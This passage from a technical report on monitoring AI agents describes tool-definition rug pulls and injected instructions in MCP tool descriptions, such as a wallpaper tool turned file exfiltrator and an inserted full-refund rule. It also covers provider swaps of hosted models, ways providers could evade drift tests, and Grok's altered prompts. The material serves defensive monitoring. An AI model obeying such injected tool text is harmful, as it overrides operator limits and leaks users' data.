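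The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's definition, including its name, description and argument schema. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, also allows a display title, icons, a schema for the results and annotations about the tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data. Clients must treat these annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. When the model calls a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the arguments.

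The description is part of the model's input, so whoever controls the description can influence the agent. If the delivery company added "Always refund damaged parcels in full" to its lookup tool, the model would receive that sentence along with the operator's $50 limit. H1 would still match, and only the hash of the tool's definition would change.

In what security researchers call a rug pull, a tool's owner maliciously alters it after the user has approved it. In an example from *ETDI* (2025), the owner of an approved tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0" changes it to search the user's Documents folder for files with financial keywords and upload them. The owner keeps the name and version number the same so that no new approval prompt appears. Clients typically don't fetch and check a tool's definition again each time they use it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also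 reports that current clients don't alert users when a definition changes.

MCP lets a server notify clients when its list of tools changes. Since the July 2026 revision, a client has to open a subscription and ask for these notices, as Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) sets out. The server replies with the types of notice it agrees to send, and the client should compare them with the types it asked for. When the list changes, the server should send `notifications/tools/list_changed`. This message doesn't include the change, so the client must request the list again and compare it with the previous one.

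A server owner who wants to hide a change can choose not to send the notice, and some clients don't respond to it even when it is sent. In *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, users complain that the editor doesn't act on these notices during a session.

### Pinning a definition

Pinning means storing the hash of an approved definition and refusing or flagging any definition whose hash differs. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) describes the security company's early tool for this, which hashes tool descriptions so that users can detect later changes. *mcpseal*, a newer command-line program, writes the hashes to a file that developers keep with their code. It then runs between the client and the server and blocks calls when a description or argument schema changes.

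The results depend heavily on which fields go into the hash. jkelly-dev1, in *hardened-mcp-server*, a developer's personal project, tested 20 ways of hashing a definition against eight harmful changes and three harmless ones. These are some of the results:

| What the hash covers | Harmful changes detected, of 8 | False alarms, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0 | 0 |
| Name and description, with text clean-up | 1 | 0 |
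| Whole definition, exactly as received | 7 | 3 |
| Whole definition, names sorted | 7 | 2 |
| Whole definition, names sorted and internal references resolved | 7 | 1 |
| The same, with text clean-up | 6 | 0 |

The developer chose the eight changes, so the scores aren't detection rates for real attacks. But they show why a client should hash more than the text a person sees in an approval window. One of the harmful changes marks an argument so that the client copies its value into an HTTP header, where every proxy on the route can read it. If that argument were a payment token, the token would leak while the description stayed unchanged.

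Sorting the names doesn't reduce detections. Removing invisible characters and collapsing extra spaces prevents one false alarm, but it misses an attack that uses invisible characters to make a description display in a different order from the one the model reads. For an agent that moves money, an occasional false alarm over a stray space seems better than missing that attack.

The client also has to hash the JSON as it arrived. jkelly-dev1 found that the standard Python software for MCP discards fields it doesn't recognise, so a hash computed after that step can't cover them.

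All 20 methods missed the eighth change, in which the attacker edited a second document that the approved schema referred to by web address. The definition itself stayed byte-for-byte identical. An operator can refuse definitions that contain such references, or download the second document and pin it too.

The project also tested whether models react to altered definitions, with 60 calls to Claude Opus 5 and the same 60 to GPT-5.6 Terra. Most of the changes had no measurable effect on either model. The exception was a schema that gained an argument with an outside web address as its default value and began to allow undeclared arguments. Claude refused the task in all six trials. GPT-5.6 made the call in all six, leaving the new argument empty but passing another that the approved schema didn't contain. These results are tentative, with only six trials per case, but they show that an operator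 can't rely on the model to notice changes that the pin doesn't detect.

A pin also has to be tied to the right server. In another of jkelly-dev1's tests, a second server used the first one's name and offered an identical definition, which matched the pin stored under that name. MCP's specification warns that the names servers give themselves may not be unique, so the operator should store each pin under the web address or launch command in the operator's own configuration.

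### How often to check

A pin detects a change only when the client fetches the tool list. Since July 2026, MCP servers have had to state how long a client may keep a copy. *SEP-2549* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind this rule, calls that time an estimate and allows servers to change the list before the time runs out.

The owner of a dishonest server can therefore influence how long a change goes unnoticed. jkelly-dev1 simulated twelve calls, 30 seconds apart, to a server that allowed five minutes of caching and changed a tool after gaining the client's trust. A client that cached the tool list for the full five minutes made nine calls while its approved copy was out of date. A client that limited caching to one minute made one such call, and one that fetched the list before every call made none. Fetching the list before every call took twelve list requests, compared with two for the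 client that cached for five minutes.

McCaffrey considers the security risk minimal because clients may ignore the suggested caching time. That holds for clients whose developers considered the risk, but an ordinary client will probably follow the server's suggestion. A reasonable compromise for the refund agent is to use a cached list for read-only tools and fetch the list again just before any call that pays out money.

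Published measurements suggest that pins will often trigger alerts, mostly for changes that aren't malicious. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and recent versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had at least one silent change, defined in the study as a change to the description or remote host while the identifiers stayed the same. Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious security finding in an automated scan, although only 56% of the scanner's findings overall were correct.

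*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) reports a much lower figure for the same registry, with 3.3% of descriptions changing within 30 days. The results are compatible because Kraishan counted only servers that had published more than one version, covered almost a year and included changes of host. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so neither study measured them, and an operator that wants a history of the definitions it uses has to keep its own.

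Comparing hashes takes so little compute that the operator can check every tool it uses. Checking only the servers that have changed most in the past would miss many changes. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, the busiest 5% of servers produced 61% of all the changes, but the 5% with the most past changes included only about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next.

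Some proposals would have servers help verify tool definitions. SEP-1766 would require every server to publish a SHA-256 hash for each tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) recorded it as still open on 1 May, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's list of changes for its July revision doesn't include it. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signed definitions. Published hashes would make honest updates easier to follow, but an owner who alters a tool can also publish a new hash, so the operator would still need its own record of what it approved.

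### When the definition stays the same and the code changes

A tool's definition describes code that runs elsewhere. If a developer at the delivery company changes that code so the order lookup returns only active orders, the definition's hash will still match.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often tools change in this way. The study sent the same test inputs to 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers, eleven times over eleven weeks. Although the version numbers stayed fixed, seven tools gave responses that differed from their recorded ones, three of them after a reinstall of the same versions. A different response doesn't always mean the code has changed, since a weather tool should give a new answer each day. Still, the result shows that an unchanged version number is weak evidence that a tool will behave as it did before.

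If the operator runs the tool server on its own machines, it can pin the code as well as the definition. Developers often distribute servers as container images, which package a program with the libraries it needs. An image's digest is a SHA-256 hash of everything in the package, including the libraries, which pinning only the main program's version may not fix. A digest always identifies the same bytes, whereas a version label can later point to a new image, much as a model alias can point to a new snapshot.

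A signed package adds evidence about who released the code. The publisher signs the package with a private key, and the operator's software verifies the signature before installing the package. If an attacker steals the key or the publisher turns hostile, the signature on a harmful version will still be valid. Signatures therefore work best with a digest in the manifest, so that a new version needs approval even when its signature is valid.

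Neither method covers code on someone else's servers. The delivery company could publish the digest of the image it claims to run, but the operator couldn't verify that claim from outside. Even a local program with a fixed digest may just forward requests to a remote service, whose code the digest doesn't cover. Kraishan also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host while keeping their registry name, so the manifest should include the host.

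The operator can check a remote tool by testing its behaviour, as Chen and colleagues propose. When the tool is approved, their program sends it a set of test inputs and stores the responses, leaving out timestamps and other values that always vary. Later it sends a random selection of the same inputs and compares the new responses with the stored ones. In one experiment with substituted tools, a check of 32 inputs wrongly accepted a substitute 0.6% of the time when the stored inputs included some that could expose the difference. Two other substitutes passed every time because none of the stored inputs could expose them.

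The choice of inputs therefore matters more than their number. Suppose 5% of the stored test orders are pending. If the delivery company's tool stops returning pending orders, the probability that 32 random inputs all miss the change is about 0.95³², or 19%. With 90 inputs it falls to about 1%. An operator that always includes a pending order will detect the change with a single request.

These tests suit tools that only read data. Testing a refund tool this way would issue real refunds, so the operator needs a test account or a practice mode from the tool's owner. Testing reduces the harm from substituted tools but doesn't eliminate it. When Chen and colleagues added their check to an agent with substituted tools, tasks that used corrupted data fell from 15 of 16 to 9. The agent's success rate was the same with and without the check, so an operator that watched only the success rate would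 have missed the corruption.

### The Grok incidents

The three changes to Grok's instructions in 2025 are a good test of the method, because the public knows roughly what changed each time. xAI makes Grok and runs it on X, so it was both the provider and the operator. The users were the ones who had no notice of the changes.

In February, Grok briefly ignored sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed an instruction from a rogue employee, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. xAI removed the instruction once users began to point it out.

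The second change came on 14 May, when Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. VentureBeat quotes xAI's statement that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also said the change had circumvented its review process for prompts, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*.

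In July, xAI itself updated Grok's instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the new instructions told the bot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

| Incident | Release-time hash | Run-time hash |
|---|---|---|
| February: instruction to ignore certain sources | Detects it only if the change went through the release process and someone else controlled the manifest | Detects it, if the employee couldn't edit the manifest |
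| May: change that circumvented review | Probably misses it | Detects it at the first request, on the same condition |
| July: update to the published instructions | Matches, if xAI approved the update | Matches, unless other code altered the approved text |

The May incident is the best argument for hashing at run time. The employee bypassed the release process, which is where a release-time check would run. A run-time check would have compared the altered prompt with the manifest at about 3:15 a.m. and could have blocked the first reply. This works only if different people control the prompt and the manifest, because an employee who can edit both can approve the change alone.

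Hashing would have done little about the new line in July if xAI had reviewed and approved it, because the manifest would have contained the hash of the new instructions and every check would have passed. To find out that an approved instruction has bad effects, a developer has to test the model's answers before release. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the July incident to a bad update. If the fault was in the code that assembled the prompt, and the resulting text differed from the approved version, a run-time hash would have revealed the difference.

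After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and invited comments on every change. When xAI updated the published instructions in July, a journalist could quote the new line within days. Publication gives outsiders a dated text to read and criticise, which a hash alone can't do, but it doesn't show that the bot is running that text. To check, users would have to compare a hash of the GitHub file with a hash of what xAI's servers send to the model. Only xAI can compute the second hash, so users had to trust the company that the two texts were the same.

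## Detecting that a hosted model has changed since a baseline

Hashes cover only the operator's own part of a request. To check whether the model has changed, an operator can send the same prompts at intervals and compare the replies with a baseline, a set of earlier replies from the same endpoint. A match means only that the endpoint behaves as it did before. If the provider was already serving the wrong model when the operator collected the baseline, every later comparison will look normal.

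Test questions with known answers are the obvious choice of prompt. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou used them to compare the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They told each version to reason step by step and decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On a second task, counting "happy numbers", GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, while GPT-3.5's again rose.

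By June, GPT-4 had mostly stopped following the instruction to reason. Its average answer to the prime number questions shrank from 638 characters to 4. It called almost every number composite and was right about half the time, because half of the numbers were composite. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the drop seen with the instruction came from the missing reasoning.

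OpenAI had published the two versions as separate dated snapshots, so this was not a silent change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case that is closer to one. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, which OpenAI can point to newer versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

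Running a benchmark often enough to show when a model changed is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A test that only has to detect a change can be far cheaper, since the replies don't have to be correct or even meaningful.

### Logprob tracking

Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the logprobs of the most likely candidates for that token. Such a simple prompt works because most changes to a model, such as fine-tuning (further training on new examples) or rounding the weights to a lower precision, typically alter all the weights, so the probabilities shift even for an unrelated prompt. A 33-token prompt improved the AUC by only about 1% over "x".

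The logprobs also vary when nothing has changed. Over two weeks, GPT-4.1's logprobs for "x" fluctuated around steady averages, so the method compares averages:

1. Send "x" several times in each of two periods and record the logprobs, which providers usually return for the top 5 to 20 tokens.
2. List every token that appears in either period. If a token is missing from one reply, give it the lowest logprob in that reply, since its true value can't be higher.
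3. Average each token's logprob within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, then average these differences over all the tokens. The result is the statistic *S*.
5. Run a permutation test on *S*.

For *n* tokens with averages *a*ᵢ in the baseline and *b*ᵢ in the new period, the formula is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Suppose only two tokens appear.

| Token | Baseline average | New average | Absolute difference |
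|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.20 | −0.26 | 0.06 |
| B | −1.80 | −1.58 | 0.22 |

*S* is then (0.06 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.14. Token A's probability fell from about 82% to 77%, and token B's rose from about 17% to 21%. At temperature 0, the model would reply with token A in both periods. A tester who could see only text sampled at temperature 1 would need roughly 1,100 replies from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at a 5% false-alarm rate.

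The permutation test shows whether 0.14 is unusual for this endpoint. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits of the pooled replies give an *S* of 0.14 or more, the p-value is 0.004 and the model has probably changed. If 300 do, a gap of 0.14 is ordinary noise.

### How small a change it can detect

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare detection methods. It takes an open model and produces 58 altered copies, with changes from tiny to severe. Some copies are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, while others have 0.1% to 100% of their weights removed or random noise added to their weights. They used five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 copies. To imitate a busy server, they mixed the test prompts with messages from real chatbot users.

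The comparison covered logprob tracking, a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and Model Equality Testing (MET), which compares the text of longer replies. Each test used ten replies per prompt from the original and ten from the copy. The costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
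| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| MET | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so logprob tracking may not be more accurate overall than the algebra questions, but it costs over 2,000 times less. It also detected smaller changes, reliably catching the removal of 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions needed about 6% to be removed and MET needed half.

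All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. One step of ordinary fine-tuning moved a small Qwen model's weights about 3,000 times as far as one step of LoRA.

The $0.14 a year pays for one request per hour, so collecting ten new replies takes ten hours. Collecting ten every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

A test request containing only "x" can miss changes that affect an agent, which the benchmark doesn't measure. For example, Anthropic adds its own system prompt only when a request defines tools, so a test without tools would miss a change to that prompt. The refund agent's operator could include its real system prompt and tool definitions with the "x". At GPT-4.1's prices, 2,000 extra input tokens per request would add about $53 a year to hourly monitoring.

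### Four months of real endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They compared each group of 24 replies with the previous 24. They flagged a suspected change only when *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

That rule is strict, because an *S* of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The shift in the worked example would not have counted. The study found 37 suspected changes. The tracking column in this table adds up the time each endpoint was monitored.

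| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Tracking, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
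| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 189 | 42.8 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Public weights don't guarantee stability, because a host can change the hardware, software or precision it uses to serve them. At the average rate, OpenAI's 19 endpoints would have had about six suspected changes, but they had none. This suggests that OpenAI kept these models steadier than most hosts did, although smaller changes could have stayed below the threshold.

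Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real. In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about the changes suspected by then. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The strict threshold makes chance an unlikely explanation for most of the 37, but without confirmed cases the researchers can't work out the false-alarm rate or how many changes they missed.

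### B3IT and border inputs

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach through OpenRouter return logprobs. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* proposes Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs only the text of the reply.

A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score. At temperature 0, most prompts get the same first token every time, but with a border input the first token varies because rounding differences between runs determine which of the tied tokens is chosen. If the model changes even slightly, one of the tied tokens usually scores higher than the others, and the first token stops varying.

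Suppose two tokens tie, and a change to the model raises one token's score by 0.01 relative to the other. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives these results for the favoured token:

| Temperature | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

At temperature 1 a tester would need hundreds of thousands of replies to detect the change. At temperature 0.001 a few are enough.

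The paper proves a general version of this for small changes to a model's weights. It measures how easily a test can detect a change by a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR² = (1/τ²) · hᵀJᵀΣJh

Here τ is the temperature, *h* is the direction in which the weights moved, *J* describes how each token's score changes with the weights, and Σ describes the spread of the output probabilities. The product *h*ᵀ*J*ᵀΣ*Jh* is the variance of the score changes, with each token weighted by its probability.

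As the temperature falls towards 0, the factor 1/τ² grows without limit. If the prompt has a single top token, that token's probability approaches 1 and the variance shrinks faster than 1/τ² grows, so the ratio falls to 0 and a small change becomes undetectable. If two or more top tokens tie, they still share the probability, so the variance stays above 0 and the ratio grows without limit, unless the change moves all the tied scores equally, which almost never happens.

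Exact ties, which should be extremely rare in theory, are more common in practice because computers round the scores to limited precision, turning many near-ties into ties. Other customers' traffic also adds small fluctuations.

The procedure has a setup stage and a test that the operator repeats:

1. Send short random prompts at temperature 0, three times each, and keep those that produce more than one first token. On most endpoints, finding a border input took fewer than 1,500 requests.
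2. Send each chosen border input 50 times and record the set of first tokens as the baseline.
3. At each later check, send each border input three times.
4. Compare the new set of tokens with the baseline set. Under the basic rule, called a support test, any token that appears in only one of the two sets counts as a change.

### Why one border input isn't enough

The support test rarely misses a tie that has collapsed to one token, but it raises many false alarms. If *k* tokens tie, and the tester takes *n*₁ baseline samples and *n*₂ new ones, the probability of a false alarm is at most

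k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

For two tied tokens, 50 baseline samples and 3 new ones, the first term is practically zero and the second is 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25, the same as the chance that three coin tosses all match. An hourly monitor using this rule would raise about six false alarms a day.

Ten new samples would lower the bound to about 0.2%, but spreading the samples over several prompts works better for the same money. Chauvin and colleagues found that five border inputs sampled 10 times each outperformed one sampled 50 times, and they settled on five inputs with three samples each.

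The tester must then combine the five results. Raising an alarm whenever any one of them differs would increase false alarms, to as many as 76% of checks. The researchers instead calculate the total variation distance between each prompt's current and baseline token frequencies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, and average the five distances. The distance is 0.5 when two tokens were equally frequent in the baseline and only one of them now appears. If the prompts vary independently, all five would shift this way by chance in only about 1 check in 1,000.

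In their field study, the researchers also counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. This removes most chance alarms, but an operator using this rule would learn of a change four days late and would never detect a fault that the provider fixed within three days.

### B3IT's results

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models and some even smaller changes. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.2 a year. At the same cost, the best other text-only method, a temperature-0 version of MET, reached 0.61. MET reached 0.88 at $67 a year. For models fine-tuned for a single step, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

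B3IT costs more than the $0.14 for logprob tracking because it sends 15 requests an hour instead of one, at about the same price per request. It collects a complete set of new samples every hour.

The researchers searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts and on 76% after 2,000. The figure rose to 78% when they included models that always reason before answering. They excluded expensive endpoints from this search, but an earlier search also found border inputs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

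They then monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Together had also redirected DeepSeek-V3-0324 to a newer version on 23 January. The study detected changes to the same DeepSeek model at two other hosts, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, and suggests that those hosts may have made a similar switch.

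Whether a prompt is a border input depends on the fine details of the model. If a prompt is a border input at one host, its odds of being one at another host are 2.4 times higher when the model is the same, but almost unchanged when the model is different. After a real change, the operator may therefore have to search for new border inputs before monitoring can continue.

### Stability Monitor

Leshin and colleagues' Stability Monitor avoids that search by sending every endpoint the same ordinary prompts. Each fingerprint takes 800 requests, about 50 times as many as a B3IT check needs. An embedding model turns each reply into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts get similar lists.

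The monitor then computes the energy distance between the old and new replies to each prompt. If *X* and *X*′ are random replies from the baseline, and *Y* and *Y*′ are random replies from the new fingerprint, the energy distance is

D = 2·E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

where *E* means the average and ‖ ‖ the distance between two vectors. The formula compares the distance between the two groups with the spread inside each group. *D* is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

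As a simplified example, suppose the model answers a prompt with "yes" or "no", and the embedding puts "yes" at 1 and "no" at 0. Half of the baseline replies are "yes", and 80% of the new ones are. A random baseline reply and a random new reply differ half the time, so the first average is 0.5. Two baseline replies also differ half the time, and two new ones differ 32% of the time. *D* is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.32, or 0.18. The monitor adds up *D* over all prompts and gets a p-value from a permutation test that shuffles the replies within each prompt.

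An ordinary statistical test raises too many false alarms when it is repeated for months. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated streams of scores and followed the common practice of testing at the 5% level after every new observation. This raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

Stability Monitor therefore accumulates evidence with e-values. An e-value is like the payout on a one-dollar bet that the endpoint has changed, at odds that give no expected profit if it hasn't. The monitor starts with one dollar and bets its whole balance on each new fingerprint. If nothing has changed, the probability of the balance ever reaching 100 dollars is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs (Ville's inequality).

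Leshin and colleagues don't specify how they turn p-values into e-values, but one standard conversion is 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.04 becomes 2.5, which is weak evidence, but six such results in a row multiply to about 244, past a threshold of 100. A p-value of 0.5 becomes about 0.7, so the product tends to shrink while the endpoint is stable. Accumulating weak evidence explains how the monitor could detect the temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 hourly fingerprints. When the product passes the threshold, the monitor records a change and makes the newest fingerprint the baseline.

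The guarantee holds only if every bet is fair given the results so far. Stability Monitor compares each new fingerprint with the same baseline, so if that baseline was unusual by chance, many later p-values could be low together. The paper doesn't explain how the system allows for this, and it gives no measured false-alarm rate. However, in the controlled tests, the monitor recorded exactly one change for each change the researchers made.

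The field results varied widely between hosts of the same model. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of Kimi K2 at the host DeepInfra triggered a change event, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, triggered none. DeepInfra may not have changed anything that often. If a host spreads requests over different kinds of hardware, each fingerprint can reflect a different mix of hardware, which leaves the monitor without a stable baseline.

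| | Logprob tracking | B3IT | Stability Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider must return | Logprobs | Visible first token at a very low temperature | Text |
| Setup | None | Search for border inputs | None |
| Requests | 1 per hour | 15 per check | 800 per fingerprint |
| Cost per year, hourly | $0.14 | $2.2 | Not published |
| Measured accuracy | AUC 0.915 | AUC 0.9, on a harder set | Four of five test changes detected at the next check |

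For the refund agent, logprob tracking is the best choice if the provider returns logprobs, and B3IT is the best substitute if it doesn't. Stability Monitor is more useful for comparing several hosts because it uses the same prompts on each one.

### How often hosted models change

The logprob study found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 years of combined endpoint tracking, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The B3IT study found eight in the equivalent of 3.3 years, or about 2.4 per year. The difference between these rates may not mean much, because eight is a small sample and the studies used different endpoints and alarm rules. An operator can reasonably expect roughly one or two large changes a year on a typical host of open models. The rate of small changes is unknown because both studies were designed to ignore them.

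These figures also don't separate silent changes from announced ones. Together listed its switch to a different Mistral model in its changelog, but a customer who never read it would have been just as surprised. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine model developers on what they disclose. Eight publish release notes, but fewer than half document behaviour changes in models that customers already use.

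An alias changes more often. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek served ten documented releases in 19 months under the single name `deepseek-chat`, about one every two months. An operator that monitors an alias should expect regular alarms and check the provider's release notes first when one occurs.

### What an alarm leaves unknown

An alarm doesn't show what caused it. The Parasail alarm was caused by a hardware switch, and one of the eight B3IT alarms was caused by a different model. On one Chutes endpoint in the logprob study, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The size of *S* doesn't show the cause either, because relabelled tokens can produce a large *S* even if the model is identical.

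An alarm also doesn't show whether the agent now does its job better or worse. To find out, the operator has to rerun its own test cases, and an average score can mislead. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 2,000 questions, asking each question ten times. The newer model's accuracy was only 1.6 points higher. Once questions answered correctly almost always or almost never were excluded, accuracy had reliably risen on 34% of the rest and reliably fallen on 28%. A new version of the model behind the refund agent could similarly handle more cases correctly overall but start mishandling pending orders.

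In Cacioli's tests, asking each question once at temperature 0 missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't. The operator therefore needs to run each test case several times, both before and after the alarm.

Many operators have another language model grade the results, and that model can change too. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of answers graded by people and rescoring them with the current grading model at regular intervals. The agent can't affect these old answers, so if their scores change, the grading model has changed. In an experiment that switched the grader from one version of Google's Gemini to another, this method detected the switch in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system under test.

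### What blocks the tests

Logprob tracking is impossible on the 77% of OpenRouter endpoints that don't return logprobs. Providers can also make tracking more expensive by setting a minimum reply length. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens per request to GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. Paying for 16 tokens instead of one raises the yearly cost of hourly requests from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still cheap.

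Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first token they generate is part of that reasoning. Chauvin and colleagues couldn't test two of OpenAI's open models on Amazon Bedrock because the service didn't return the reasoning. On some other endpoints, the model generated up to several hundred reasoning tokens before its visible reply, which makes each request much more expensive.

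Contracts can also restrict this testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products. Providers are unlikely to use such clauses against an operator that checks an endpoint it already pays for, but a company that monitors many providers and publishes the results takes a greater risk.

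A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the test requests and answer them with the old model. A request that contains only "x" and arrives every hour is easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that providers could be tempted to do this, but argue that it could create inconsistencies that others could detect, and that getting caught would damage a provider's reputation more than undisclosed updates would. An operator can make its tests harder to recognise by sending them from the agent's usual account, at irregular times and with the agent's real system prompt.

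## Testing whether an endpoint serves the model it names

If the endpoint was already serving the wrong model when the operator collected the baseline, the baseline can't reveal the error. To find it, the operator needs a reference, meaning outputs or weights of the genuine model from a source other than the endpoint under test.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use the same two-sample test for both tasks and change only the source of the first sample. Finding a trustworthy source for that sample is often harder than the testing itself.

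Suppose the refund agent's operator moves from Claude to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Meta publishes the weights, and many companies host them. A host could save money by serving the 8-billion-parameter version instead, or by storing the right weights at lower precision (quantization).

### Asking the model its name

The easiest test is to ask the model what it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four open models and 8-bit copies of them identity questions, 500 times each. The replies contained only general facts, such as the family name "Gemma" and the developer Google DeepMind, so the small Llama and the large one would both answer "Llama". When asked directly about their size or precision, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time and often refused or made up a figure.

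A system prompt can also change the name a model gives. Cai and colleagues told three models from other developers that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, and the models mostly repeated this. Occasionally one contradicted the instruction and named its real developer. The expected name is therefore almost no evidence that an endpoint serves that model, although a wrong name is a reason to run a proper test.

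### Matching replies to known models

LLMmap (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) identifies a model from how it answers prompts rather than from its stated identity. According to Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026), it identifies 42 model versions with eight specially designed prompts. This is a classification method, in which the tester collects answers from known models and then finds which of them the unknown endpoint resembles most.

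Classification suits an operator that doesn't know which model it is using. It is less useful for checking a specific claim, because a good classifier ignores small differences. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that developers of fingerprinting methods want to recognise a model's origin even after somebody has fine-tuned it or deployed it differently. An operator that pays for full precision wants a test that detects such changes.

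Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit quantized copy. Accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing, although the same approach had earlier reached about 98% on text from different models. A classifier of this kind would therefore probably identify a quantized Llama as the original.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues test a narrower question, whether the endpoint's replies and the reference's replies could come from the same distribution:

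1. Choose a set of prompts and how often to use each, which together form the prompt distribution. The main experiments used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, with equal probability.
2. Collect an average of ten replies per prompt from the endpoint, at temperature 1 and with a limit of 50 tokens.
3. Collect as many from the reference, with the same settings.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets.
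5. Get a p-value from a permutation test, or by repeatedly drawing two sets from the reference and measuring how far apart they fall by chance.

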